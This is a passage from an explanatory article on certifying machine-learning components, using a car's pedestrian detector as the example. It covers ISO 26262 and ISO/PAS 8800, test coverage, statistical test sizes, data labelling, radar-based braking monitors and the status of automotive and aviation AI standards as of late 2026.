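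Higher coverage does not reliably mean harder tests. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Some of the images were adversarial, meaning altered slightly to mislead the network. Sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower MC/DC coverage, with a correlation of −0.54. The experiment used only one network and one method of altering images.

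*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a more basic reason to doubt coverage. High coverage means the tests activate the features the network learned in training. If the training images contain few people at dusk, the network may have no neurons for recognising them. A test set with the same gap could then reach full coverage without testing the detector at dusk.

Neuron coverage can still hint at the changed weight, since it falls slightly if the neuron now gives 0 for every test image. But this is a weak warning, because neurons can be inactive in testing anyway. Usman and colleagues measured another network, which tracks a runway's centre line from camera images, and found that about a third of its neurons never became active during the tests.

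### The missing specification

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component must do and then check each step of the design against that specification. For the detector, training images replace much of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that they are a poor substitute, because a specification covers every possible input, whereas a training set contains only examples and may include too few rare dangerous situations, or none. Training does not verify the network, since it fits the network to those same examples.

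A pedestrian is hard to define in terms that a program can check. Salay and Czarnecki consider describing one as a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. Nearly everything that fits this description is a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair may not fit it. To check it in an image, a program would also need definitions of a leg and an arm, which are about as hard to write as a definition of a pedestrian.

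Engineers can still specify parts of the behaviour. For example, moving a pedestrian by one pixel or adding snow to the scene should not change the detector's output. A team can test such properties on thousands of images without knowing what any weight means. These tests might expose the changed weight, but a detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" would pass them all.

Salay and Czarnecki also propose that teams use machine learning only where they cannot fully specify the requirement. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be precise enough for ordinary programming with radar or laser sensors, but "detect pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot. If the car only has to avoid whatever is ahead, the obstacle requirement may be enough.

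The lack of a complete specification also affects how a team treats failed tests. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 as treating every failed software test as serious, at every ASIL. But a detector that is right on 98 per cent of 10,000 test images fails on 200, and retraining it to fix those may cause failures on others.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to single units and the other 41 to the architecture. They assumed that a project uses machine learning only inside units and connects the units with ordinary code. They then sorted the 34 unit-level techniques into three groups:

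- **Applicable as they stand.** Most of these treat the unit as a closed box, such as tests of boundary values. Fault injection also works, for example by randomly changing weights.
- **Applicable after adaptation.** A walk-through, in which reviewers go through a unit step by step, needs a different form because nobody can read the network.
- **Not applicable.** One example is the rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a trained network.

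About 40 per cent of the 34 techniques (roughly 14) did not apply. The rest applied either as they stood or after adaptation. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so they are less useful for the highest-risk functions.

The 2018 follow-up by Salay and Czarnecki covers every software requirement in Part 6 and adds eight topics for coding guidelines, for a total of 83 methods. Its assessments of the same 34 unit-level techniques show where the problems are:

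| Techniques for single units | Number | Assessment for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Design notations | 4 | Already in use |
| Design principles, such as no recursion | 10 | Not applicable |
| Verification, such as inspection and static analysis | 8 | Generally applicable, but dependent on making the network understandable |
| Kinds of unit test | 5 | Mostly applicable |
| Ways to choose test cases | 4 | Applicable if there is a partial specification |
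| Structural coverage | 3 | Only through substitutes such as neuron coverage |

The ten design principles are the closest to MISRA C. Salay and Czarnecki also find the eight coding-guideline topics not directly relevant to a trained model, although low complexity, clear diagrams and good naming might make the model easier to understand. These findings concern the trained model, but the principles still apply to its inference code. They also class back-to-back testing as not applicable, which seems too strict, because it works well for comparing a trained network with the C code generated from it.

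In the follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much depends on having a specification and a readable implementation. They gave each technique one point at each ASIL where ISO 26262 recommends it and two where it highly recommends it, then averaged the points over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification still usable | Testing still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
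| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, so at most 26 per cent of the verification techniques and 52 per cent of the testing techniques would still apply. A partial specification would make some of the others usable. The percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of each technique, but they support relying more on testing than on review.

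Both analyses used the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. The second edition, from 2018, added concurrency to the topics for coding guidelines, which helps with inference code on a graphics processor but not with assessing learned weights. The larger change has come from outside ISO 26262. Garikapati's *From Traditional Coding to the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* also lists ISO 21448 and ISO 8800 as standards for car software, and these two cover some of what ISO 26262 leaves out.

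In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. The rule on variable names, for instance, exists to make software clearer, so a team could use any accepted method of doing that. This would remove the bias towards languages like C, but for a neural network the team would still need to find a method that works.

### Were coding rules ever meant to show correct function?

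Supporters of coding rules can reasonably call the changed weight an unfair test, because the rules do not ensure that programmed code functions correctly either. No MISRA rule would catch `decel = 80U` typed instead of `decel = 800U` in `must_brake`, and no modelling rule caught the wrong number in the Gain block. Salay and Czarnecki describe the purpose of coding guidelines as consistency and comprehension.

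The objection is correct that the checker would accept both the 80 and the changed weight. But comprehension matters because it affects what people do next, which differs between the two cases.

| Question | `decel` is 80 | `weight[5][12]` is −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer judge the number? | Yes, a car can brake much harder than that on a dry road | No |
| Is there something to compare it with? | A requirement or a test-track measurement | Nothing that sets this weight |
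| Does a failed test lead to the fault? | Yes, the calculation has only a few steps | Rarely, as thousands of weights affect each answer |
| Can the team correct it separately? | Yes, by changing one constant | Usually not, as retraining changes many weights |

Coding rules make programmed code easier to review, test and correct, which helps people find wrong numbers that a checker accepts. The rules do the same for a learned function's inference code, but not for its weights.

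Calibration tables, which are common in engine software, are a harder case for this argument. They can hold thousands of numbers, and a MISRA checker cannot check their values either, but each entry usually has a unit and a physical meaning. If a table gives the braking available on different surfaces, an engineer can expect the value for a wet road to lie between those for dry road and ice. A large table is therefore still reviewable if a person can tell what each number should be, so the difference is not simply between code and data.

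The rules also help engineers find the cause when a learned component fails. If the detector misses a pedestrian and its inference code has many unchecked errors and possible overflows, the fault could be in the code or in the weights. If the code complies with the rules and matches the original network in back-to-back tests, the engineers can start by checking the training images.

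## Using the standards written for machine learning

A team that has checked the pedestrian detector's inference code still needs evidence that the trained weights are good enough. For cars, the main document on that evidence is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for "functional insufficiencies", where a system does harm although nothing in it is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore applies when a detector misses a man in a dark coat, whether an engineer calls that a malfunction or a functional insufficiency.

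ISO 21448 (2022) applies to functions that must perceive their surroundings correctly through sensors, especially emergency functions such as automatic braking. It does not apply to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, but ISO/PAS 8800 does.

Aircraft developers have no finished equivalent. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing one together, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has issued guidance and is preparing rules.

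| Step for the detector | Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating conditions | Clause 9, on safety requirements | EASA's "operational design domain" |
| Specify the data | Clause 11 | EASA's guidance on data management |
| Control the training | Clauses 11 and 15, on data and tools | "Learning assurance" in EASA's guidance and the ED-324 draft |
| Test against a target | Clause 12 | EASA's guidance; ED-324 draft |
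| Show that the car runs the network the team tested | Clause 12, with ISO 26262 for the code | ED-324 draft, with DO-178C for conventional software |
| Monitor in service | Clause 14 | EASA's guidance on performance monitoring |

The table omits hazard analysis because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves it to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The team therefore needs its safety goals before it starts the first step.

### Operating conditions and data

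An operational design domain is a list of the conditions in which a component has to work. For the detector it might be:

- speeds up to 50 km/h
- daylight, dusk and street lighting, but not unlit roads
- dry weather and rain, but not snow or ice
- a camera that tilts downwards by no more than one degree
- adults, children, wheelchair users, people with prams and people crouching

The team can then write a testable requirement, such as "report a pedestrian in the car's path by the time the car is 25 metres away". The car needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, so this leaves a margin. Engineers can also see from the list that they must decide what the function should do when the driver turns onto an unlit road, which they could otherwise overlook.

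Under EASA's approach, the operating conditions also determine how a team selects, collects and prepares its data, which is why *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls them crucial to the developer's argument. For example, three kinds of light, two kinds of weather and five kinds of pedestrian, each fully visible, partly hidden or mostly hidden, make 90 combinations. With 200 different people in each, the team needs 18,000 people. The specification should state how many people are needed rather than how many images, because a car that films city streets on sunny afternoons can collect a million images without a single wheelchair user in the rain.

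ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for a safety analysis of the data set, in which the team works out how a gap or a mistake in the data could lead to harm. For example, if the people who label the images skip pedestrians who are mostly hidden by parked cars, the network learns to ignore them. EASA similarly expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to check that the data are representative.

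The error rate of the test labels has to be lower than the failure rate the team wants to measure. In a test with 30,000 pedestrians, a detector that misses one in 10,000 should miss about three, but if 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, there are 300 labelling errors. Rechecking only the cases where the detector and the label disagree isn't enough, because if the labeller and the detector both overlook a pedestrian in a dark coat, the test counts the detector's output as correct.

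### Controlling the training

The team should record the random seed, the settings, and the versions of the data, the training program and its libraries. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools because, for example, a faulty image-resizing routine could distort every picture the network learns from, and no check of the C code in the car would find the fault.

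Test images also have to be kept out of the training set. Splitting video frames at random puts neighbouring frames of the same person into both sets, so the test score includes detections of people who were in the training images. Splitting by place and day avoids this.

A less obvious mistake is to train many networks and choose the one with the best test result. Suppose 20 networks each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and a network with that miss rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The team should choose its network using a separate set of images, then use the test set once, on the chosen network.

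### Testing against a failure rate

Suppose the requirement allows the detector to miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. The formula that Damera and colleagues applied to their warehouse robot gives the number of independent trials, *n*, that the detector must get through without a miss for 95 per cent confidence:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) = 29,956 (rounded up)

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the claimed rate, which gives 30,000. A test that allows some misses has to be longer:

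| Misses allowed | Trials needed for "fewer than 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | about 77,500 |

The team has to choose its row before the test. If it plans for no misses, gets one, and then adds trials until the figures look right, the confidence is no longer 95 per cent.

Assessors should pay most attention to the word "independent". A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 120 nearly identical images of a person who crosses the road in four seconds, so a supplier that reports 30,000 images without a miss may have tested only 250 people. With 250 trials, the same formula supports a miss rate no lower than 1.2 per cent, about 120 times the claimed rate.

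A detector that performs well on average can also perform badly in one condition. If 2 per cent of the encounters happen at dusk, about 600 of the 29,956 trials will be at dusk. Six hundred trials without a miss show only that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 200 at dusk. To support a rate of one in 10,000 at dusk, the team needs 29,956 dusk trials. Few teams could run that many trials for each of the 90 combinations, so they have to decide which conditions are dangerous enough to test separately and argue that the others are similar.

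The other hazard is braking hard unnecessarily, which is naturally measured per hour of driving. To support a claim of less than one false braking in 100,000 hours, the team needs about 300,000 hours without one. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would take 375 days, and strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the team retrains the network. Simulation is faster, but Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the team first justify its confidence in the simulator, including the software that runs it.

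A mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling, but usually for a narrower property, such as pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to one particular image do not change the network's answer. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that pointwise robustness does not support a claim about the whole system, because it covers only images close to those the team already has. Standards bodies are also working on statistical methods. BSI's draft on using them to assess robustness, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), went out for comment in February.

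### Installing the network and watching it in service

The test results apply only to the network that was tested. If the team then converts the weights to eight-bit integers, the car runs a slightly different network, and missing a single pedestrian that the original network detected is enough to fail a test that allows no misses. The safest course is to run the statistical test on the installed version, with the car's own processor and libraries. Back-to-back testing against the original network still helps to find where a difference comes from.

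The comparison should start at the camera, not at the network's first layer. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the ED-324 draft as treating the model and the data processing it needs as a single "machine learning constituent". The data processing matters because training programs and cameras often store colours in a different order. If the car's software swaps red and blue, the detector receives pictures unlike any it learned from, even though the weights and the inference code can both be correct.

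In service, false braking is easy to notice, but a missed pedestrian leaves no trace in the detector's own log, so the car needs some other sign of the failure. It could, for instance, save the last ten seconds of images whenever the driver brakes hard and the detector has reported nobody. The record should include the version of the weights. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a warehouse forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Because the forklift keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, nobody can tell what to repair or who is responsible.

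ISO/PAS 8800 covers field data collection, followed by retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. If engineers retrain a network on images of pedestrians it missed, they can no longer use those images as test cases, so each round of retraining needs new test images.

### A programmed monitor around the detector

Many projects try to depend less on the weights by adding a simple programmed monitor that limits what the learned component can make the car do. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering this design. It is also one of the three uses of AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers industry in general. IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, addresses how a system should behave after something fails.

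Suppose the car also has a radar. The following function receives the braking that the controller requests on the basis of the detector's report, and permits hard braking only if the radar has found something ahead as well:

```c
uint32_t limit_braking(uint32_t request, bool radar_confirms)
{
    uint32_t limit = radar_confirms ? 800U : 200U;   /* cm/s^2 */

    return (request < limit) ? request : limit;
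}
```

A tool can prove that this function never returns more than 200 cm/s² without confirmation from the radar. The proof holds for every possible set of weights, so it remains valid after retraining, unlike any test result. It also requires that the brakes keep to the limit, that no other code bypasses the monitor, and that the detector cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. The goal of never braking hard without cause now depends largely on these few lines and on the radar, so they need the coding rules and checks for that goal's ASIL.

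The monitor's braking limit can cause a collision when the detector correctly reports a pedestrian but the radar finds nothing. If the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, the monitor holds the braking at 200 cm/s² and the car hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold. Without the monitor, the car would have stopped in 16 metres.

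#### Hazards the monitor cannot perceive

`limit_braking` does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because it leaves a braking request of 0 unchanged. The engineers could add a second monitor that brakes whenever an object is within the stopping distance. But if this monitor takes its distances from the detector's list, it will not brake for the missed pedestrian either, because that pedestrian is not on the list.

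The second monitor can catch some misses by using the radar. But a simple radar cannot easily distinguish a person standing still from a drain cover or a sign, and engineers often make the software ignore stationary objects to prevent false braking. To tell them apart reliably, the monitor would have to recognise pedestrians, which would require a neural network too. Monitors work best for hazards that a simple sensor can measure directly, such as too much braking, too high a speed, or any solid object in the way.

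Even a monitor with its own sensor helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor's radar misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. They would fail together more often if half of each one's misses involved people partly hidden behind parked cars, who make up 1 per cent of encounters.

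| | Partly hidden (1% of encounters) | All others (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses | 5% | 0.05% |
| Radar misses | 50% | 0.5% |
| Both miss | 2.5% | 0.00025% |

Over all encounters, the detector and the radar now both miss the same pedestrian about once in 4,000, which is 25 times as often as before. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against assuming that failures are independent and recommend using, where possible, experimental data on how they coincide. For the car, that means testing the detector and the radar together on the same people.

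### Status in December 2026

None of the documents written for machine learning binds a car maker by itself. An ISO standard is voluntary until a contract, a regulator or a law makes it compulsory, though ISO/PAS 8800 is practically compulsory for a supplier whose customer demands it.

| Document | Status | Rules for the surrounding code |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, 2022 | ISO 26262 |
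| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, December 2024; ISO is replacing it | ISO 26262, including its coding guidelines |
| ISO 26262, third edition | Draft | The 2018 edition applies for now |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft of a recommended practice | DO-178C, including its coding standard |
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposal | Existing aviation rules |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report, January 2024; information only | Existing functional-safety standards |
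| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft requirements | Existing functional-safety standards |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 | The team's choice, which it has to defend |
| IEEE 7009 | Voluntary standard, 2024 | A separate coding standard |
| MISRA's SC WP1 | White paper | A separate coding standard |

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without a person supervising them. It calls for a safety case and lists the topics the case has to address, but doesn't set pass criteria for tests. MISRA's white paper on automated driving, SC WP1, is a shorter starting point. It treats personal transport as a service and covers the safety argument over the whole life of the vehicle and its parts.

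#### Cars

ISO has started to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a full standard in several parts, and registered the first two on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. A project that needs requirements on training data will therefore have to work from the 2024 ISO/PAS 8800 for some time.

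It is less clear what the next edition of ISO 26262 will contain on machine learning. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024), UL Solutions expected the new edition to adapt Part 6, on software, to machine learning and to extend an annex on configuring it. A 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026 and should close in early January. The scope in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* does not mention machine learning and still excludes nominal performance. It also exempts systems already under development when the edition is published. In *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), HORIBA MIRA expected publication in late 2027. A team developing a braking function now can therefore stay with the 2018 edition.

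Vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them, but in April 2026 the United Nations group considering AI in these regulations was still preparing a reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Flaherty reports in *2025 Automotive report highlights code quality, AI and safety* that 71 per cent of the car developers in Perforce's 2025 survey were adopting the draft of ISO/PAS 8800. The final text had been out for a few months at most, so "adopting" probably meant reading and planning for it more often than having a finished safety case.

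#### Aircraft

ED-324 is late. In August 2025 the joint committee had a target of June 2026 and was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" in response to the EU's AI Act. They form a general framework, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's plan to connect it to the existing aviation regulations through a second proposal. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. Until EASA adopts them, an applicant must agree with the agency on what evidence it will accept.

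#### Industry and railways

TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469 and turns its advice into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, describes Part 1 as a document to use with the applicable functional-safety standards, so it won't remove the need for a language subset. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment planned for publication in April 2027, would add guidance on machine learning to the European standard for railway software.

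Industrial machinery shows how much a standard's protection depends on the law behind it. Ståhl and Romani, of the European Trade Union Confederation, report that in May 2026 the EU exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. In their example, a forklift would still have to meet the general rules for machines, but its buyer could not count on the manufacturer having a legal duty to meet the AI-specific ones.

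### Missing thresholds

ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how often a detector may miss a pedestrian. One supplier could set a target of one miss in 1,000 and another one miss in 100,000, and both could follow the document. According to the introduction, AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptable risk. Each project has to build its own argument that its risk is acceptable.

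The reply is reasonable about the number itself. If 100,000 cars each meet ten pedestrians in their path every year, one miss in 10,000 means 100 misses a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of those pedestrians an attentive driver would avoid anyway, which differs between an emergency function and a car without a driver. The reply is a weaker defence of letting a project decide what counts as a trial, because a rule that images of the same person count once, or that dusk needs a separate result, would make sense for almost any pedestrian detector.

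An international technical report on this was started in June 2026, and DIN lists it as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Until such a report exists, the customer should put the missing details into the contract: the maximum miss rate, the confidence level, what counts as one trial, and the conditions that need separate results.

### Systems that keep learning

The first issue of ED-324 covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It excludes systems that keep learning in flight. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, even if developers freeze the resulting model. The highest level it covers is C, so it does not apply to learned components at levels A or B, the two most severe.

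These limits exclude some of the uses that would most need guidance. The committee says the limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, and that a second issue will cover more techniques. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The test figures support the committee's position on systems that learn in service. If a detector updated its weights every night, the 29,956 trials it passed on Monday would be evidence only about Monday's network. The team would have to either repeat the test every morning or prove that no update can make the detector worse, and that proof would require a complete specification, which the detector lacks. A manufacturer can get most of the benefit of learning in service by collecting data from the fleet, retraining in the laboratory and releasing a tested update a few times a year.

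Excluding networks that were trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is harder to justify on these grounds, because such a network stays the same after the test, just like the pedestrian detector. The difficulty is in the earlier steps, since the network generates its training data through trial and error, and a data specification written for labelled images does not fit such data.

The cap at level C applies only to the learned item, so that item can still be part of a function that requires a higher level. Aviation practice allows a lower level for one item if an independent item, developed to the higher level, also prevents the failure. A conventional monitor can be the independent item if it can detect the hazard.
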